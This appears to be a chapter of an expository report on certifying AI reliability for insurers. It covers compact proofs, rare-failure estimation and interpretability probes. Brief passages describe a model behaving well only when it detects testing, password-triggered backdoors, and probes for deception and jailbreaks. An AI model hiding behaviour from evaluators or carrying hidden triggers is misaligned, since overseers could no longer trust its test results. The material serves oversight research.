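The verifiers in the previous section mostly prove that a network treats an input and its near neighbours alike. An insurer would rather have a limit on how often the network is wrong across all the inputs it receives. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first to show directly that such a limit can come from an explanation of how a network works. The network it studied has only 8,320 weights and picks the largest of four numbers.

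### What the proof has to show

Each of their theorems has the same form:

average score over the input distribution ≥ b

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the network's accuracy and b is a certified bound on it. To state the theorem, someone has to specify the input distribution and a rule for deciding which answers are right. Here every sequence of four numbers is equally likely, and the right answer is the largest number.

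The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, which a person writes once, that a certain program never returns a figure above a network's true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second is a run of that program on one particular network's weights. The program returns b, and the number of arithmetic operations it performs is roughly the length of the proof.

Two such programs need no explanation of the network. One always returns zero, which is a valid but useless bound. The other runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but is far too slow for most networks. An explanation helps if it leads to a program that is much faster than the second and still returns a useful bound.

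Any explanation leaves out some of what the network does, so the proof assumes that the unexplained parts do as much damage as they could. Suppose the explained part of a network scores the right answer 10 points above every other answer. If the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 4 points, the network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof has to count the answer as wrong, even if the real reduction is always close to zero.

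A wrong explanation therefore lowers the bound, because it leaves more of the network unexplained, but it can't produce a false guarantee. Sengupta and colleagues worried about "explanation theater", but an insurer could check such a proof without judging whether the explanation was convincing.

### How the network finds the largest number

The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no ReLU units. The attention head combines information from the four numbers in proportion to their attention weights. The network then scores each of the 64 possible answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

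Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

They examined the weights and found that the network works in two steps. First, it gives more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, it puts about 77% of its attention on the 50, 23% on the 49 and almost none on the other two. Second, it copies the numbers it attends to by raising their scores as possible answers. The 50 receives the most attention, so it gets the highest score.

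Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 1 sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6. Other parts of the network hardly matter. The network has weights for each number's position in the sequence, but when Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number can also affect the output without passing through the attention head, but this effect is small too.

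### How the explanation shortens the proof

Without an explanation, the proof has to check all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and the other two are 12 and 7. The combined effect of the 12 and the 7 lies between the effects of each alone. So if the network is right on every sequence that combines 50 and 30 with just the 12 or just the 7, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30, it must also be right on 50, 12, 7, 30.

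The proof then only has to check about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, each with a few cases for how often the numbers repeat. The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers instead of checking each order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position hardly matters. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position.

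The proof goes further by using the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number. It sets a gap and treats every number at least that far below the largest as the most harmful of them. It then doesn't have to check these smaller numbers individually, which leaves about 2,000 combinations of the largest and last numbers to check.

But the proof has to count a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. If the required gap were always 5, for example, the proof would count about 23% of all sequences as wrong for this reason alone.

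| Proof | What it checks | Operations | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 16.8 million sequences | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | About 87,000 combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Best sub-cubic | About 2,000 combinations of two numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

These are averages over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof.

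The details of a proof strategy can make a large difference. Without one technique, the best sub-cubic proof would certify only 34.9%. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, the technique moves most of the shared variation into one part before bounding either, so the proof counts it only once. This avoids the kind of error we saw with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

### Do better explanations give better proofs?

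One way to measure how much a proof leaves unexplained is to count the values it must look up because no explanation predicts them. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 values unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The shorter proofs generally use more of the explanation.

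Gross and colleagues didn't fully understand the parts they couldn't shorten. They could see that the network copies numbers, but not how its matrices combine to do so. They had to multiply the matrices out in full to check the copying.

They also tested whether more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Many of the sub-cubic proofs simplify the attention scores to a single pattern, in which attention rises with a number's size. This pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, but the ratio varied between networks, and the simplification is more faithful when the ratio is higher. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the bound was about 59% of true accuracy in networks with a ratio of 750, and 54% in those with a ratio of 500. The ratio explained about 41% of the variation in the bound. This supports using a proof to measure faithfulness, although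 the effect is modest and the networks were all very similar.

Across all 102 strategies, however, the proofs that use the most understanding certify the least accuracy, because they also simplify the network the most and each simplification discards some detail. A fair comparison of two explanations therefore has to consider both the bound and the length of the proof.

### What the bound would do to a premium

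The cubic proof guarantees an error rate of at most 4.69%, while the true rate is 0.08%. If the refund agent had the same true error rate and the same certificate, and the insurer had no other evidence, the insurer would have to allow for 46,900 errors a year at $50 each, or $2,345,000. The agent would actually make 800 errors, costing $40,000. A premium based on the proof would be about 59 times as high as one based on the true error rate, and a premium based on the best sub-cubic proof would be more than 370 times as high.

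Ordinary testing would do about as well with very little effort. If a network makes no errors on 64 random tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 4.7%. A network with a true error rate of 0.08% has a 95% chance of passing all 64.

The proofs are even further from what the insurer needs for severe failures. A limit of 1 in 10 million would allow the network to be wrong on only one of its 16.8 million sequences, but the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 of them uncertified.

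Even so, the proof has some advantages over 64 tests. It is certain, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. It also shows which sequences it covers. All of the network's errors must be among the uncertified 4.69%, so a company could use a slower method for those sequences and let the network answer the rest. If the refund agent had such a proof, staff could handle the 46,900 uncertified requests a year, and the insurer could ignore ordinary errors on the remaining 953,100.

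The insurer can also adapt the proof to a change in the input distribution. Gross and colleagues bound the accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so if some groups become more common, the insurer can recalculate the average with new weights. However, the new bound may be weak if most inputs come from groups with weak bounds. Someone who sent only sequences whose two largest numbers are nearly equal could make the sub-cubic bound worthless.

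The proof also scales better than brute force. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences or a wider range of numbers. There are more than 10^36 possible sequences of 20 numbers, and checking them all would take about 2^70 times as much computing as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%. This is well below the true accuracy of about 99.5%, which Gross and colleagues had to estimate by sampling.

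### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to larger proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. An explanation of a network usually leaves many small errors that look like random noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof that can't show why they cancel has to assume they all add up.

Suppose the refund agent's score for a request includes 10,000 unexplained terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 1 in either direction, but in the worst case they add up to 100. If the agent makes the right decision by a margin of 20 points, these terms will almost never change it, but the proof has to allow for the possibility that they do.

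More layers make this worse, because each layer starts from the overestimate of the one before. If each of three layers multiplied the overestimate by a hundred, the final error bound would be a million times too large.

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in their one-layer network, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. They could simplify the product with little error. Simplifying each matrix separately would have taken less computation, but assuming the worst about how the errors combined made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

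The method of bounding the remainder also matters. In one group of proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified the last number's direct effect on the output, which is already small. They certified 63.3% accuracy with a carefully chosen bound on what they had left out, but only 0.0003% with a cruder bound.

A better explanation could solve the problem if it showed why the remainders cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason a person could understand. The remainders might just happen to have mixed signs, and the only way to confirm this would be to do the whole calculation. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which would give an estimate instead of a proof.

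### Using a proof to test an explanation

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare competing explanations of the same networks. Each network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

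Two earlier groups of researchers had given different explanations of how small networks do this. One explanation was that each unit responds the same way to whole families of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof and applied it to 100 trained networks, but it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them.

They then found that the units work in coordinated sets, which the earlier work had missed. As a result, a possible answer's score depends almost entirely on how it differs from the right answer. In an idealised network where this held exactly, all 14,400 pairs would be equivalent, and one run would check them all. The proof constructs this idealised network and calculates how far the real one can depart from it. Wherever the right answer's lead over the others in the idealised network is larger than the possible departure, the real network must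 be right.

This proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to check every pair by brute force. But for about half of the networks it certified nothing, although the brute-force check found an average accuracy of 100%. An insurer that relied on the proof would offer good terms to about half of the networks and refuse the rest, even though they were equally reliable.

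Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the units it required. Among the 55% of networks with no such mismatch, the average bound was 91.7%.

The researchers who proposed the earlier explanation had tested it causally by intervening on the networks' units. The results seemed to support the explanation and did not expose its gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it. Certifying the refund agent by intervening on its components, as Sengupta and colleagues propose, could therefore miss similar gaps.

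A tight bound from a short proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against one. The earlier explanation was right about individual units, and its proof may have failed because its assumptions about everything else were too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of networks, recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. An explanation that lists every input and output would be accurate, but its proof would be as long as a brute-force proof.

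### Networks with ReLU layers

Gross and colleagues' network had no ReLU units, which make up a large part of most transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units and about 180,000 weights in use. The transformer adds two numbers and starts again from zero at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle. They knew what the ReLU layer did to these angles, but only because they had run it on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does this. It has to calculate a score that is highest for the correct sum, and this score equals the area under a certain curve. The layer approximates that area by numerical integration, with each ReLU unit contributing one rectangle.

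We can use this explanation to bound the network's error. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so between two points 0.05 apart its height can change by at most 0.1. From the width and position of each rectangle, we can then calculate the most its area can differ from the area under the curve. We add up these maximum differences for all the units to get a bound that holds for every pair of numbers, without running the network on any of them.

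For the network they studied most closely, the bound on this error was between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the correct result. The actual error was between 3% and 5%, so the bounds were 11 to 16 times too high. One reason is that some rectangles overestimate the area while their neighbours underestimate it. Yip and colleagues knew that these errors partly cancel, but had no efficient way to prove by how much.

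The researchers trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the structure that the explanation requires, and most of those 100 networks also fitted the rest of the explanation well. But the proof only limits the error in one layer's output, so it doesn't certify the accuracy of the whole network, even though the networks answered every possible question correctly. An insurer couldn't use the proof to calculate a number of wrong answers or a price.

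### Larger models and weaker claims

Since then, several researchers have applied formal methods to explanations of other networks. Most have proved something about the explanation itself rather than a limit on how often the network is wrong.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe are responsible for a particular behaviour. They use the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that, for every input in a specified region, the outputs of the circuit and the whole network differ by no more than a set amount. In their tests on image networks, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the image.

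Such a proof could show that the supposed forgery detector accounts for the refund agent's decisions on one receipt and all slightly altered copies of it. Like a proof of local robustness, it would not show that those decisions were right.

More than one circuit can also pass the test. Hadad and colleagues describe a small logical network whose output always equals its second input. One component computes this alone. Two other components compute it together, but neither can do so alone. Both circuits match the network exactly, so even a perfect match doesn't identify a single correct explanation. That wouldn't matter to an insurer who only wanted a bound, but it could matter in a dispute about which component caused a loss.

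*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing or modifying models so that claims about their circuits are easier to check. A solver, a program that searches for violations of logical conditions, can then test whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a readable program for every input in a stated range. When a circuit is too complex to check directly, the solver checks a simpler description of it, but this doesn't show whether the description matches the circuit. The paper doesn't aim to verify whole language models.

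In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about a transformer's attention on one input and try to prove that it holds for all small changes to that input. For example, they can certify that the same parts of the input continue to receive the most attention. This would make an explanation of a single decision more reliable, but the proof covers only inputs close to the original.

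*BlockCert* (2025) comes closest to the scale of a commercial system. It replaces each block of TinyLlama, a language model of about 1.1 billion weights, with a simpler substitute and records how closely the substitute matches the original. The model built from these substitutes predicted a set of test texts almost exactly as well as the original.

*BlockCert* also includes a computer-checked theorem that combines the errors of each block into a limit on the error of the whole model. The theorem requires a limit on how much each block can magnify an error that reaches it. If each of 20 blocks could double an error, an error in the first block could be about 500,000 times as large by the end, so the problem of compounding error remains. More importantly, the figures for TinyLlama come from measurements on sample inputs, so the resulting limit on its error is only as reliable as those measurements.

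In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reported that compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still worked only on small models. Gross, Wu and their colleagues certified a network's accuracy on tasks no harder than finding the largest of 20 numbers or combining two rearrangements of five objects. Yip and colleagues studied a larger network, with about 180,000 weights, but bounded the error of only one part of it. All of these networks have a single layer and perform a task with an exact mathematical definition, which nobody has for a correct refund.

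## Can an explanation estimate failures too rare to sample?

The proofs in the previous section must allow for the worst case in whatever they leave unexplained. Gross and colleagues suggested assuming the typical case instead. The resulting estimate could be enough for an insurer, who needs calibrated figures more than certainty.

The Alignment Research Center has worked since at least 2022 on calculating such estimates from a network's structure. It aims to prevent AI catastrophes, but like the refund agent's insurer, it wants to know the probability of an output too rare to appear in tests.

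### The presumption of independence

In an earlier example, 10,000 unexplained terms of +0.01 or −0.01 could in the worst case overturn a decision the refund agent made by a margin of 20 points. But someone who knew nothing else about the terms would probably treat their signs as independent coin tosses. On that assumption, their total has a standard deviation of 1, and the probability that it overturns the decision is less than 1 in 10^80.

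Now suppose someone discovers that the terms come in groups of 100 that always share a sign. The total then behaves like the sum of 100 coin tosses that each add or subtract 1 point. Its standard deviation is 10, and the terms overturn the decision about 2% of the time.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The reasoning treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians have long used it to guess whether a statement is true. In 1971, Erdős and Ulam published an argument of this type for Fermat's last theorem, more than 20 years before anyone proved the theorem (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). The argument is that high powers are so sparse among the whole numbers that two of them would hardly ever add up to a third by chance.

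Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and arguments about it, return a best guess, and revise that guess when given a new argument. It is hard to decide which arguments should count. If someone searched through the 10,000 terms and pointed out 100 negative ones, the observation would be true but misleading. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can use the sound arguments without accepting the spurious ones.

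*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that further arguments would raise its estimate of p, the estimate should already be higher. An insurer would want the same, since a predictable error in p would make the premium predictably wrong.

### Rare outputs in small language models

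Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem experimentally. They tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random inputs. The models were trained transformers with one, two or four layers. Given some text, each model scores about 48,000 tokens and outputs the one with the highest score. Wu and Hilton generated eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters.

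The researchers chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, in which random sampling would usually not produce the token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, the technique that speeds up tests of self-driving cars, and use the model's internals to choose which inputs to test. One calculates how much each input token raises the target token's score, then samples more of the tokens that raise it. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with higher scores. It borrows from a technique for finding text that bypasses a language model's safeguards.

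Another method extrapolates from the activations just before the model's final step. It splits each run's activations into two parts, the component along one direction chosen for its importance to the target token and everything else. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, as if the two parts were independent. From 65,000 runs it gets about 4.3 billion combinations, and it counts how many would produce the target token.

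Suppose the refund agent fails severely only when it mistakes a forged receipt for a genuine one and also mistakes a stranger for a member of staff. Each mistake happens on 1 request in 3,000. In 65,000 test requests, a tester would see each mistake about 20 times, but probably never both together. If the mistakes are independent, the tester can multiply the two rates to estimate that both happen on 1 request in 9 million. But if the same confusing wording causes both mistakes, both could happen on as many as 1 request in 3,000.

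Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula in which p is the true probability and q is the estimate:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A correct estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. This is a reasonable scale for an insurer, since overestimating p may lose it a customer but underestimating p may bankrupt it. The average scores were as follows, with lower scores being better:

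| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling (helpful tokens) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling (random walk) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models. A simpler extrapolation method, which assumed the scores follow a bell curve, did little better than guessing the same value for every token.

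Even the best methods scored about the same as a method whose estimates were all roughly ten times too high. For the refund agent, an error of that size would turn a premium of $965,250 into one of nearly $9 million. The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy. Many of the estimates were zero, which the formula can't score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities of other tokens, but an insurer would have no true probabilities to use for this adjustment.

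Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a deliberately scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. A refund agent that failed only when it received a secret password would pose a similar problem, because a search would be unlikely to find the password.

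The weakness of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method was that it assumed independence. When they gave it many more runs, its estimates improved but then levelled off, and they were still worse than those from importance sampling.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried a different approach on the same models and tokens. Their method starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and makes slightly altered copies of them. It repeats this until the remaining activations produce the token. If each round keeps a tenth of the activations and it takes seven rounds, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 million.

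These estimates had less overall bias than those of the older extrapolation method, which were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But the new estimates also varied more in accuracy from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An insurer choosing between the two methods would therefore first have to decide how much worse it is to charge too little than too much.

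Both experiments are much simpler than the refund agent's work, since they use strings of random tokens and count a single output token as the failure. Parulekar and Liu describe one study that comes closer, in which Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They steer the model towards unsafe replies, sample from the steered model, and correct the estimate for the steering. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model, but someone still has to choose the prompt.

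### The matching sampling principle

If we score each request as 1 when the refund agent fails severely and 0 when it doesn't, p is the average score over all requests. A general method for calculating a network's average output would therefore also give us p.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Under this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, the explanation's length grows at most in proportion to the number of weights.

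The algorithm also has to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. The centre has no formal definition of this, but gives an illustration. Suppose the only available argument supports an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would treat only those 100 inputs as exceptions, because there is no argument that the other inputs also produce 1.

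An explanation could satisfy a loosely worded version of the principle just by containing the answer. The centre rules this out by requiring that the explanation be written first and that the algorithm then use it to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

The argument for the principle is that a large departure from what chance would produce must have a cause, and an explanation can describe that cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, so their outputs tend to agree. Given an explanation that describes this reuse, the algorithm can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output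 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% then has no deeper cause, but given an explanation that rules out the other 90 bits, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations.

In the second case, the algorithm is only somewhat better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that an algorithm can match sampling. But the centre expects to do much better on highly structured networks. In its example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe. Given the three conditions, an algorithm could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about 3 million runs in total.

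The principle is a bold claim because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. If true, it would also provide a practical test of an explanation. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's research, suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. An explanation would then be good enough if it let someone predict the network's behaviour at least as well as sampling does.

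### Estimating without running the network

The centre's main result so far is the 2026 method from the first section, which carries summary statistics, rather than individual samples, through a network with random weights.

Suppose a single unit's total z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the time z is negative, and the ReLU replaces it with 0. In the other half, z averages about 0.798, so the average output is half that, about 0.399 (exactly 1/√(2π)). A similar calculation gives a variance of about 0.341.

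If a unit in the next layer subtracts one such output from another, independent one, its total has a mean of 0.399 − 0.399 = 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If this total also followed a bell curve, the average after the ReLU would be 0.826 × 0.399, or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because the total doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, both of the earlier outputs are 0 a quarter of the time, so the total is exactly 0 far more often than it would be under a bell curve.

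Wide layers reduce this error, because a sum of 256 outputs is usually much closer to a bell curve than a sum of two. Wu and colleagues also reduce it by tracking statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones measure how units vary, alone and in pairs. Cumulants of the third order and above are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activations depart from that shape.

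The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known because the inputs follow independent bell curves.
2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the totals in the next layer.
3. Approximate how the ReLU changes these cumulants.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then report the average of the output.

Higher orders make the estimate more accurate but take more computing to track. A layer of 256 units has 256 averages, about 65,000 pairs and about 16.8 million triples, but the best versions of the method store the triples in a compressed form. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version can achieve a given average error with less computing than sampling, and that the factor by which it is more efficient grows in proportion to the width of the layers.

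The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to make the code fast.

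For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3, which varied from network to network. They gave the method about as much computing as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that much computing, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

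If the same ratio held for the refund agent, the insurer could estimate a p of 1 in 10 million with about as much computation as 100,000 samples require. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million clean tests to show that p is no higher than this. A 30% error in either direction would put the premium between about $700,000 and $1.23 million, whereas the insurer's three earlier values of p gave premiums that differed fiftyfold. But the 100,000 figure is extrapolated from a test with 5,695 samples, and the refund agent's network doesn't have random weights.

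### From random networks to trained ones

Training can create patterns that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three units each output +1 or −1 equally often, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Any two of them look unrelated, so the rule can't be detected from averages or pairs, only from a third-order statistic. A similar rule linking ten units would require a tenth-order statistic, and a layer of 256 units has about 10^24 of those. If the refund agent failed severely only when a request combined ten ordinary features, its network might contain a rule like this.

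No algorithm could track every tenth-order statistic, but it could track one that had been identified as important. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to give the algorithm "advice" that identifies the important patterns, and to update this advice after each step of training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the much harder inductive step. One idea is to treat the trained weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, although the center says this doesn't quite work as stated.

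The centre has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. For these networks, the advice is a list of coefficients that describe the function the network computes before its final step. The remaining problem is to add up an infinite series built from these coefficients quickly enough to compete with sampling.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network, adjusting its weights to reduce its estimated error. A network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights became less random. If the approach worked on larger networks, a developer could use it to measure p and also to lower it, even if no severe failure occurred during training.

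The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Nobody has one for refund requests, and Wu and colleagues list handling inputs that are available only as examples as an open problem. Finally, someone would have to write a program that recognises a severe failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could make this judgement, but the second model's mistakes would then affect the estimate.

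In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's new executive director describes its research agenda as "an ambitious bet".

### Could an insurer trust the estimate?

One reason for doubt is that a trained network may have no short explanation. Gross and colleagues suspected this of the small errors left over in their proofs. The lack of a short explanation is less of a problem for an estimate than for a proof, because an estimator can presume that unexplained errors are unrelated and mostly cancel. The centre also doesn't require explanations that people can understand. It expects most to be too complex for that, and allows them to be as large as the network. These allowances make the principle easier to satisfy, but nobody has proved that it holds for trained networks.

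A more serious problem for an insurer is that the estimate comes with no proof of its accuracy. In the example with 10,000 terms, the first estimate was less than 1 in 10^80, but accounting for a single missed pattern raised it to 2%. Nothing in the first calculation indicated that it was wrong. A worst-case proof would have been far too pessimistic, but it could not have underestimated the risk.

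The explanation could also be false, and the algorithm might have no way to check it. The Alignment Research Center argues that this is acceptable if another algorithm writes the explanation during training, because the estimates would then be accurate on average over the random choices in training. The center estimates that finding the explanation might take as much computation as the training.

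That reply assumes that whoever produces the explanation does so honestly. The refund agent's developer would pay less if the explanation left out a dangerous pattern, so an insurer would want to supervise the work or have an auditor do it. The centre also considers a version in which the algorithm can't simply trust the explanation, but the time allowed for the estimate would then have to be multiplied by the number of weights. For a network with 330,000 weights, an estimate that would have taken one second could take almost four days. The centre doesn't expect this version to be feasible.

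Calibration on rare events is also hard to check. Parulekar and Liu point out that even with 4.3 billion runs, a token with a probability of 1 in 1 billion appears only about four times, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%. Checking a method on more common failures would take fewer runs but could be misleading, since the older extrapolation method overestimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens the most.

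An insurer could instead check a method's estimates for many rare outputs together. If the method gives each of 10,000 harmless outputs a probability of 1 in 10 million per run, then 1 million runs should produce about 1,000 of them. A total of 5,000 would show that the method underestimates these probabilities, but a total of 1,000 would not show that its estimate for the severe failure is right. Developers train agents to avoid severe failures and have no reason to train them to avoid harmless outputs, so the two may depend on different parts of the network.

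## What can interpretability show about large language models?

The proofs and estimates described so far work only on small networks or very simple tasks, so nobody can yet calculate p for a refund agent built on a large language model. But an auditor with access to the model's weights and activations can look for particular defects. Suppose the agent has learned to treat anyone who claims to be staff as staff, and fraudsters could use this to get into the company's accounts. The agent's activations might reveal this defect even if testers never think of making that claim, or if the agent detects that it is being tested and behaves well.

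### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple formula for estimating one property from a model's activations. To build one for fraud, an auditor collects requests labelled honest or fraudulent, records the activations that each produces, and fits a weight to each activation. The probe's score is the weighted sum of the activations. If there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, a request that produces activations of 3 and 1 scores 6 − 1 = 5, and one that produces 1 and 2 scores 2 − 2 = 0. A probe that flags scores above 3 would flag only the first request.

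Probes take little compute and can work very well. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) lists earlier probes that detect factual falsehoods, strategic deception, harmful code and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a demanding test on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect when a user wanted to do harm, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of these used jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in prompts with new jailbreaks.

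But an auditor can only build a probe for a problem she already suspects, because she needs labelled examples of it. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The refund agent's activations might differ clearly between forged and genuine receipts even though the agent approves both.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. An auditor could run the refund agent on ordinary requests and notice that a "member of staff" feature was unexpectedly active whenever the agent approved a large payment. Auditors can therefore use the autoencoder to find possible defects that nobody had thought of. However, it reproduces the activations imperfectly, and its dictionary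 may contain no feature for the defect that matters.

Smith and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the same task of detecting harmful intent. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on prompts from new sources. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they read activations rebuilt by the autoencoder rather than the original ones, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

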